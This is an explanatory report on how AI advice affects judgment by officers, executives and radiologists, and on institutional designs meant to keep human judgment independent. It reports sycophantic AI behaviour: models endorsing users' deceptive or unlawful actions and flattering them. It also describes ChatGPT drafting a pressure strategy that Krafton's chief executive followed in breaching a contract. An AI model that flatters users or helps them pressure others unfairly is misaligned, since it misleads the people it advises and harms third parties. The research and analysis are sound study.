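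People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance that someone would change their answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

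These percentages include changes to both right and wrong answers, so we can't tell from them whether the people who knew most about AI were better at spotting its mistakes or just less willing to change their minds. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder. That is sensible if the adviser is better at the task than they are, but participants had no way to know whether it was.

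Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which people could see enough to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for members of the public. Cadets had done better during practice, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly compared with the public's 52%, but the estimates adjust for that difference.

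The cadets changed their answers less often overall, so some of this difference could be plain reluctance. Kahn and colleagues tried to test for that by counting how often people failed to change their answer when the AI was right, and found almost the same rate in both groups. But the count seems to include people who already had the right answer, so it can't show whether cadets also rejected more good advice. A better sign that the cadets were using judgment is that they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing as when it was still being tested, while the public made almost no distinction.

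Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI. The cadets were also about 22 years old and had not yet commanded anyone. Horowitz and Kahn point out that relatively junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft. A commander reading about the Chinese ship also had no visual cue comparable to an aircraft's wing shape.

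### Executives and a share price

The best-known experiment on executives found that AI made their forecasts worse. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent share prices of the chip maker Nvidia and asked them to predict what the price would be in a month. Half of them, chosen at random, then discussed the question with colleagues in small groups. The others consulted ChatGPT and, according to the technology site Dataconomy, were told not to talk to anyone. Everyone then gave a revised forecast.

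Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers gave people too much assurance.

The change in optimism is fairly convincing, since participants were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT. The result on accuracy is much weaker, because everyone forecast Nvidia's share price over the same month. If the price had risen far enough, the optimists would have been more accurate. The experiment had nearly 300 participants but only one outcome, so it can't show that consulting ChatGPT usually makes executives' forecasts worse. Some of the gap between the groups may also reflect the benefit of talking to colleagues.

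*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that language models make this kind of mistake. The models' forecasts extended recent trends in a share's returns, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic overall, and their ranges were too narrow. People extend trends in a similar way, so an executive who has just studied a price chart may make the same mistake and take the model's forecast as confirmation. The same problem arose with the pathologists, who had often made the AI's error on their own.

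The forecasting teams that caught up with professionals in 2026 were much better advisers than a chatbot that an executive questions for a few minutes. A company could avoid some of these errors by using such a team. But its executives would need to know that the two kinds of AI forecast differ, and they would learn very little about which to trust from Nvidia's share price a month later.

### An adviser that agrees too readily

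An AI adviser can also fail by agreeing too much with the person it advises, which researchers call sycophancy. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes agreeing with a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, from agreeing uncritically with someone's interpretations and judgments. A leader can look up a fact like that, but will find it harder to check whether an adviser called a plan sound because it is sound or because the leader obviously liked it.

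An invented example shows how such an adviser differs from one that merely makes mistakes. A chief executive faces 1,000 decisions, each with two options, and initially favours the right option in 700 of them. One adviser forms its view independently and is right 80% of the time. The other would be right 90% of the time, but it gives way in half of its disagreements with the chief executive, which lowers its accuracy to 80% as well.

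| | Independent adviser | Agreeable adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Objections to the chief executive's 300 mistakes | 240 | 135 |
| Objections to the chief executive's 700 right choices | 140 | 35 |
| Chance that the chief executive is right when the adviser agrees | 90% | 80% |

The two advisers have equally good track records, but the agreeable one leaves more than half of the chief executive's mistakes unchallenged. Its agreement is also weaker evidence that the executive is right than the independent adviser's. But its rare objections deserve particular attention, because they are right 79% of the time, compared with 63% for the independent adviser's.

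Most of the research on overriding AI can't detect the harm a sycophantic adviser does by failing to contradict people. Berger's group, for example, counted only cases where the AI contradicted the person's own answer. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research indicating that people probably don't notice the problem themselves.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict with another person and repair the relationship, and more convinced that they were right. The study's 2025 preprint reports that people trusted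 the sycophantic AI more.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more encouraging result for decisions. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as dividing money between investments, forecasting the stock market or giving to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without AI, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

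The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It made 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, and its tone was agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks. Yet people who used it moved away from their initial leanings on average. The gap between people with opposite initial leanings was 0.22 standard deviations narrower than among those who had no chatbot. In tasks with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

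This is probably because the chatbot flattered people but also told them things they had not considered. The agreeable adviser in the example similarly points out 135 mistakes that the chief executive would otherwise have made. More sycophancy reduced the benefit. With the more sycophantic chatbot, people moved less from their initial leanings, and the gap was not clearly different from that among people with no chatbot. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, which gives companies some reason not to build it.

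The two papers conflict less than they appear to. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, an experiment by Cheng's group compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to be the opposite, so it did not test whether people would have been better off with no AI. The papers also studied people in different situations. Someone in a quarrel wants to be right, while someone who has just read about an investment task has little reason to defend their first thought. Executives are in both situations at different times, and sycophancy probably matters more when they have publicly backed a merger than when they are still comparing offers.

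Leaders can also get an AI system to agree with them by how they ask. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes how this could happen with a proposed acquisition. A supporter of the deal chooses the evidence and asks an AI system to justify the decision rather than evaluate it. The system produces a figure that makes the supporter's assumptions look precise. Every step in the calculation could be correct, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, which lies in what the system was asked.

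### A chief executive who asked again

In a March 2026 ruling, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many American business disputes, described in unusual detail how a chief executive used ChatGPT. The executive, Changhan Kim, runs the South Korean video game company Krafton. In 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that makes *Subnautica*, for $500 million plus up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The contract left the studio's two founders and its manager, Ted Gill, in control, and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for specified kinds of misconduct.

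By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release a sequel, and Krafton's finance team expected the extra payment to be about $192 million. Vice Chancellor Lori Will found in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (2026) that Kim thought Krafton had overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover". He began to consider dismissing the three men.

On 2 June a senior colleague, Maria Park, warned Kim that Krafton would probably still owe the money even if it had cause to dismiss them, and that it might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which replied that the payment would be difficult to cancel. He complained to Park about the contract and kept using the chatbot. At its suggestion he set up a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal over the payment or take over the studio.

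Kim also asked ChatGPT what to do if there was no deal. It drew up a strategy that included getting Krafton's version of events to the public first, locking the studio out of the platform where it would sell the game, and preparing materials for a legal defence. Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. The company falsely told fans that the founders were considering an invitation to lead work on the game again. On 1 July it dismissed all three men.

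Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. She reinstated Gill, gave the studio extra time to earn the payment, and left damages for a later phase of the case. Krafton said it disagreed with the ruling, according to 80 Level's *Court orders Krafton to rehire Subnautica studio's CEO it fired*.

Kim had good advice. A person and ChatGPT had both told him that Krafton would find it hard to avoid the payment. ChatGPT's first answer was plainly unwelcome, so it was not sycophantic, and an objection from an adviser that tends to agree deserves extra weight. Kim instead asked how to put pressure on the studio, and got a long, detailed answer.

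In the medical studies, a radiologist can ignore an AI system's opinion of a mammogram but can't get a more convenient one by asking how to defend the opposite diagnosis. A chief executive can ask a chatbot or a human adviser to defend the opposite view, but a lawyer or a colleague may eventually refuse, and Park raised the risks in writing. A chatbot has no job or reputation to protect by refusing, and the executive can keep its answers private. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT conversations, including the one with its discouraging answer, so nobody can see how he worded the question.

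The ruling does not establish that ChatGPT caused the breach. Kim was already considering the dismissals before he consulted it, and he might have followed much the same plan without it. Court cases are also a selective sample, because an executive who asks a chatbot about a doubtful plan, learns that it is risky and drops it will probably never appear in one.

### Where direct evidence is missing

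Horowitz and Kahn defend the use of ordinary people by citing research that the public is often a good stand-in for political elites and that experts' decisions are often little better. Their argument is reasonable for psychological tendencies. Nothing suggests that generals or chief executives are immune to wrong answers stated confidently, and the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were misled despite their expertise. The argument is less persuasive for the conditions in which leaders work. Even a large sample of the public cannot show what happens when a false claim passes through several offices before anyone has to decide, or when the person asking a question can dismiss the people who answer it.

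The most relevant experiments either test people early in their careers or ask participants a single question. Kahn and colleagues describe their work as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and suggest studying mid- and late-career officers next. They also propose experiments with teams to see what happens when an organisation's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants.

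Research on executives is at a similar stage. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* argues that managers under intense time pressure may hand too much of their thinking to AI and stop asking important questions. This is a plausible prediction rather than an observed result. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy is running an experiment on sycophancy when people use AI for advice on economically important decisions, because earlier studies have tended to treat AI as a friend or confidant.

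Nobody appears to have tested generals, ministers or chief executives with planted errors, as Dratsch's team tested radiologists. Such a test would also have to include their staff. In the Chinese ship case, it would have been useful to measure how often anyone between the analyst and the commander asked to see the original intelligence, and how often they asked before the aircraft took off.

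## Which institutional designs have preserved independent judgment

Organisations have long tried to stop one person's opinion from swaying another's. Breast-screening programmes have two specialists read each mammogram separately, and Israel's military intelligence service employs officers to argue against its own conclusions. Such designs add people or steps between advice and a decision, but a person can complete every step without catching a mistake. A design preserves judgment only if it helps people catch more errors without leading them to reject so much good advice that their decisions become worse overall.

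### Two readers for every mammogram

Blinded double reading of mammograms hides each reader's decision from the other, because a specialist who sees a colleague's verdict first may simply agree with it. Two readers are standard in Europe, while one is the norm in the United States, according to de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

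*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screening examinations in the Netherlands. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers, who did not know what the first had decided, found another 82, raising detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 examinations. They also recalled 530 more women who turned out not to have cancer.

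The second reading cost little. Each examination cost €66, and less than 10% of that paid for the radiologists. If both readers cost the same, the second added at most about €3.30 per examination, or roughly €4,000 for each extra cancer found, not counting follow-up tests.

Some of the gain came from the programme's rule of recalling a woman if either reader wanted to, so adding a reader was bound to increase recalls. Of the women whom only the second reader recalled, 13% had cancer, compared with 21% of those the first reader recalled. A single reader who recalled more women would probably have found some of the 82 cancers too, but the study did not test this. Most of the extra cancers were small or at an early stage, and some might never have caused harm.

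Some breast screening centres in England let the second reader of a mammogram see the first reader's decision, and others hide it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices among 1.1 million women. When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. If the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made almost no difference.

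Hiding the first reader's decision from the second had no clear effect on how often cancer was found (0.88% of women with blinding and 0.86% without). English centres send disagreements to a third reader or a panel, which may limit the harm from conformity. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which blinding raised the share of cancers caught from 76% to 83% in a programme without such arbitration.

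De Vries and colleagues found that second readers in Scotland were more likely to agree with a first reader who had more experience than they did. A junior official might likewise be more likely to agree with an AI system known to outperform everyone in the office.

### AI as the second reader

Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, so its breast screening programme has good reason to let AI replace one of the two readers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the records of 45,602 women from two London centres, with pairs of specialists deciding the cases that needed arbitration. One person and the AI did about as well as two people. Using the AI required 46% fewer readings, counting the cases it could not process, but 53% more arbitrations.

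The records covered more than three years after each screening, so the researchers knew which women were later diagnosed with cancer. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI had together flagged about a third of these later cancers, compared with 14% for two human readers. The specialists who arbitrated overruled most of the AI's early warnings, and the figures fell to 8% with the AI and 6% with two human readers.

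Across all types of cancer, the arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recommended recalling the woman. Some of these decisions were reasonable, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could check the cancer's location. But in 24 others it had marked only the right place. Arbitration also removed about 33 false alarms for every cancer it dismissed, so following the AI every time would have sent thousands more women for unnecessary tests. An independent AI can detect things that people miss, but that helps only if whoever settles the disagreement can tell when the AI is right.

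The strongest trial result for AI in screening comes from a design that removed much of this independence. In Sweden's MASAI trial, the AI sorted examinations into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and it marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that this design caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, without increasing false alarms. *Randomized trial shows AI supported mammography improves sensitivity*, in The ASCO Post, reports that it also cut the radiologists' workload by 44%. Independence is therefore not the only way to catch more errors, at least where people can check advice by looking at a marked spot.

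### A second person to break ties

Berger and colleagues propose a scheme in which nobody sees the AI's answer before giving their own. One person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also works without the AI's advice, decides between them.

The researchers simulated this scheme using the unaided answers in their ten datasets. The scheme was right more often than people with AI advice in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It did 10.4 points better than people with advice when the AI was right, but 11.89 points worse when the AI was wrong.

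The difference lies in how each approach settles disagreements. People who see the AI's answer after forming a view mostly keep their own, but a tie-breaker answers the question with no earlier view to defend. In disagreements where the AI was right, tie-breakers gave its answer 71% of the time. Where it was wrong, they rejected its answer only 47% of the time, although people working alone were right in about 69% of all cases. People often get the same cases wrong as the AI, so a tie-breaker may make its mistake without having seen its answer.

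In 1,000 average decisions, there would be about 210 where only the AI is right and 130 where only the first person is right.

| How the disagreement is settled | AI errors stopped (of 130) | Right AI answers adopted (of 210) | Right decisions (of 340) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person sees the AI's advice and decides | 104 | 71 | 175 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 61 | 149 | 210 |
| The AI's answer always stands | 0 | 210 | 210 |

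The tie-breaking scheme produces more right decisions than advice does, but it lets through more than twice as many of these AI errors. On these averages, it does no better than following the AI every time. The tie-breakers' d′ is about 0.48, barely above the 0.43 for people with advice, while their response bias is −0.31 instead of 0.63, so most of the gain comes from siding with the AI more often. An organisation that wants more right answers may prefer the scheme to ordinary AI advice, but one that mainly fears a rare disaster should be wary of it.

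The scheme needed a second person as tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points when that person was a strong performer, but did 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice when the person was a weak one. An organisation could therefore save its best people for the disagreements.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tested the same scheme against majority votes among people on six datasets, including two on geopolitical forecasting. The scheme was more accurate on all six and needed 28% to 44% fewer people. But it only works for questions with a few fixed answers, and a leader who disagreed with the AI would have to hand the decision to a tie-breaker. Few presidents would agree to that, though they might accept the tie-breaker's answer as advice.

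### Delays, questions and written reasons

Another approach leaves one person in charge but uses "cognitive forcing functions", which make it harder to accept advice without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them on people choosing which ingredient to replace to cut a meal's carbohydrates. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

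| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced to pause or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

People caught more of the AI's errors when they were forced to pause, but on questions the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that they used the AI slightly less when it was right. The three devices for forcing a pause did not differ significantly. People who trusted the AI more, or liked their version of the system more, tended to do worse when it was wrong, so users' approval is a poor guide to which design to use.

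Requiring written reasons produced a clearer improvement in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students at an American university wrote a short research proposal and then received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four contained planted flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and about half, chosen at random, had to write a reason for each decision.

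Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who did not. They also accepted 86% of the sound ones, against 81%, but that difference could be chance. These rates give a d′ of about 1.3 with written reasons and 0.5 without, so the students who wrote reasons were both more cautious and better at telling good suggestions from bad. These figures cover all the suggestions, not only those that contradicted a student's own view, so they can't be compared directly with the figures from Berger's datasets.

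The reasons students wrote were often shallow. They justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding", and some gave the same reason for rejecting every flaw. Having to write a reason may have made them read more carefully, even when they wrote little. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the typical time spent deciding rose from about two minutes to five.

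Half of the suggestions were flawed and each student saw only eight, so looking for flaws was worthwhile and the habit had no time to fade. Hospital software has asked doctors for reasons thousands of times, and some doctors in Alabama learned to pick a meaningless one. Asking for written reasons therefore seems better suited to occasional, important decisions than to routine ones.

The questions people are asked when reviewing AI advice also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced their overreliance most, without making the work feel harder. Asking how the result would change if a step were different worked less well, although participants considered it more helpful. Asking both questions worked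 no better than asking about assumptions alone.

An organisation could also stop the AI from recommending anything. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared AI that gives recommendations with AI that helps people assess hypotheses. The 290 participants were equally accurate with both, but recommendations made them settle for less evidence and changed the kinds of error they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. Removing recommendations may therefore protect people's standards of evidence.

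AI that only sometimes gives advice leaves people some decisions to make alone. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found that when the AI sometimes withheld advice, people who considered themselves financial experts were more willing to accept the advice they did get. People who rated their expertise low tended to be less willing. All the advice in the experiment was sound, so the results don't show whether anyone became better at catching mistakes.

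### Planted errors

Airport security staff rarely see a real bomb. To keep them alert, software inserts images of weapons and explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection. The software then tells screeners that the image was a test and whether they spotted it. Supervisors also get a measured detection rate, which ordinary work hardly ever provides.

Experiments published in 2007 by Jeremy Wolfe's group support the idea. Volunteers who had been searching for rare targets did short sessions with common targets and feedback on their answers. Afterwards they missed fewer rare targets, mostly because they had become more willing to say that a target was present, so false alarms rose too. That trade-off is reasonable at an airport, where rechecking a bag takes a few minutes.

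Evidence from real checkpoints is weaker. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled fake weapons or explosives past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although the security agency already used projected images. In at least one test, the tester hid the item on their body, where images of bags would not have helped anyone find it. Nobody knows how many attempts would have succeeded without the images.

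In the earlier example, a ministry's AI gave 1,000 recommendations with only five errors, and about one in 12 of an excellent checker's objections was right. If the ministry planted 45 more errors, nearly half of the objections would be right. This would give the checker a reason to stay alert and prove the checker's skill to colleagues. But apart from the objections to planted errors, still only about one in 12 would be right. Planting errors therefore keeps a checker in practice, but colleagues must still investigate objections that are usually mistaken.

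The ministry would need to plant realistic mistakes and reliably withdraw them before anyone acted on them. A planted intelligence report about nuclear cargo could lead to the same aircraft launch as a mistaken one. The designers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and a checker may learn to recognise planted errors by their style.

Leaders make too few decisions for planted errors to measure their own judgment well. A leader who caught nine of ten planted errors in a year could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Planting errors in staff work, or in exercises based on old cases, would give a much better estimate and carry less risk.

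### Rival advisers and devil's advocates

The political scientist Alexander George argued in 1972 that presidents should organise disagreement among their advisers, an arrangement he called multiple advocacy. Advisers with different views argue in front of the president, and a neutral official makes sure unpopular options are heard. George thought this would work only if no adviser had a large advantage in information, staff or skill, if the president took part, and if there was enough time to argue.

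George's evidence came from historical cases, which cannot show what a president would have decided under a different arrangement. AI could undermine his conditions. A department with a better AI system might win arguments whether or not it was right. If every department used the same system, they might stop disagreeing, or they might all argue from the same factual error.

After Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973, Israel's military intelligence service set up a small, permanent office to argue against its own assessments. Before the attack, the service had assumed that Egypt would not go to war yet. A junior officer had written that an Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the report on. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, wrote in 2007 that the office employed experienced, respected officers and sent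 its papers directly to the head of military intelligence and other decision-makers. Any analyst could also write a paper disagreeing with the official view.

The office still existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack surprised Israel again. One failure doesn't prove such an office is useless, since its successes may be secret and another design might have failed too. But nobody has published a record of how often its objections were right, so there is no good evidence that it helped people catch more errors.

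Experiments suggest that sincere dissent works better than assigned dissent. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups produced more and better ideas when they faced a sincere dissenter than when they faced someone playing devil's advocate. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues likewise found that real disagreement did more than assigned disagreement to keep group members from looking mainly for information that supported their first choice. People may discount an objection when they know the speaker has to make it.

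Assigning someone to dissent can still be better than having no dissent. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only one expert's recommendation. An AI model can produce objections in seconds, but because it can argue fluently against anything, its objections are useful only when they point to a fact someone can check.

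AI advice may also make human advisers less frank. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) model an adviser who can predict what an AI system will tell the decision-maker. Suppose an aide thinks a project will cost €100 million and knows the AI will estimate €140 million. If the minister always averages the two estimates, the aide can bring the average to €100 million by claiming €60 million.

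If there is only a 50% chance that the minister will ask the AI, the aide's best answer in the model is €92 million. The minister then settles on €116 million if they ask the AI and €92 million if they don't, and both figures are wrong. The aide here wants the minister to reach the right answer, but an aide with another aim could use the same method. A minister could reduce the problem by telling advisers whether they will consult the AI and asking advisers to show how they reached their figures.

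### A second AI model

Asking a second AI system is quicker than assembling rival advisers, but its value depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. If each answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the first makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 questions.

| | Independent mistakes | Second system repeats 60% of the first's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| First system's mistakes that the second contradicts | 47.5 | 20 |
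| First system's right answers that the second contradicts | 47.5 | 20 |
| Mistakes on which both agree | 2.5 | 30 |

In both cases, when the two systems disagree, either one is equally likely to be wrong, so someone has to investigate. Shared errors make the systems 12 times as likely to agree on a wrong answer (last row), and nothing alerts the principal when that happens.

Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is a different quantity from the one in the table. Still, it suggests that buying a second leading model gives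 much less protection against errors than its accuracy implies.

A person and an AI may complement each other better than two people do. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that replacing one of two human readers with AI raised the number of cancers flagged from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women at centres that arbitrate every recall. But one person and the AI also missed 40 cancers that two people had found. An organisation can test two advisers on its own old cases with known answers and count the mistakes they share. It should choose the second adviser partly for making different errors, even if another is slightly more accurate.

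### Sources, time and the power to stop

None of these designs helps much if everyone relies on the same false claim. The commanders who prepared to intercept the Chinese ship needed someone to go back to the original intelligence. An organisation can make that easier by linking each claim to its source, labelling what AI produced, and letting named people halt a decision while they check.

Some direct evidence supports labelling the source of a first opinion. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms that either another radiologist or an AI had already marked. When they knew which of the two had made the marks, they corrected the first reader in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. They were also more likely to correct a wrong first opinion if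 it came from the AI. Most of the AI mistakes they corrected were false alarms, so labels may be less helpful for noticing what an AI has missed.

Citations can also give false reassurance, as they did when CORA's wrong answers cited sources that seemed to support them. A link is most useful if someone opens it and checks whether the source supports the claim, which takes time and expertise.

People who doubt a source can do little without the authority to act on their doubts. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, who claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. According to a 2004 Senate report, the one American intelligence official who had met him raised doubts the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever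 Curveball had said, and the official could not stop the speech.

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these safeguards for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

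These rules were due to apply from August 2026. Recent amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they would still be competent when part of the system is unavailable. Nor do the two articles set what share of errors overseers must catch or how long they should have to look. A company could train its staff, give them a stop button and comply on paper without finding out whether they notice a bad recommendation. Requiring regular tests with planted errors would partly fix this.

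The Act would not cover many of the leaders who most need such safeguards. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its list of high-risk uses does not include advising a chief executive on an acquisition.

### Rare, urgent decisions

A minister who has to decide by Monday morning whether to rescue a bank cannot build up a track record of similar decisions or hold weeks of debate. The minister could still take a few minutes to write down a provisional answer, and what would change it, before opening the AI's recommendation. The minister should not show this answer to the AI or to staff until both have given their views, since either may lean towards what the minister seems to want.

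The minister's staff could adapt a procedure from a British breast-screening trial, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The ordinary readers never saw the AI's opinion. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI disagreed, a panel of senior readers reviewed the case with the AI's marks in front of them. Similarly, two officials could assess the bank without AI while others ran the system. The minister would then spend the remaining time on the points where the officials and the system disagreed, and ask someone to trace the few facts the decision depended on.

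Such preparation is more valuable under time pressure, because when a commander has only seconds, the organisation has to do its checking beforehand. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that people abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong AI answer about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this detectably more common, although there were few such cases, but it did seem to make people follow the AI's wrong answers more closely.

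Whether competitors would accept the cost of checking depends on how often they make the decision, because checking thousands of decisions a day is expensive. Britain's shortage of radiologists shows how quickly a second human reader can come to seem optional, even in a public service without competitors. European screening guidelines recommend two readers, which protects the practice from cuts by any one hospital trying to save money. A company reviewing loans or job applications may similarly need a rule that also binds its competitors.

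Checking a rare decision usually costs very little compared with what is at stake. Paying four people to spend a weekend examining a bank rescue or a merger would not put anyone at a serious disadvantage, so competition is a poor reason to skip it. Delay is riskier when a rival can act first. A bidder may lose a company to a faster buyer, and a commander who waits an hour may lose a ship. Rival armed forces have no common rule requiring them to wait, and each has reason to doubt that the others would obey one.
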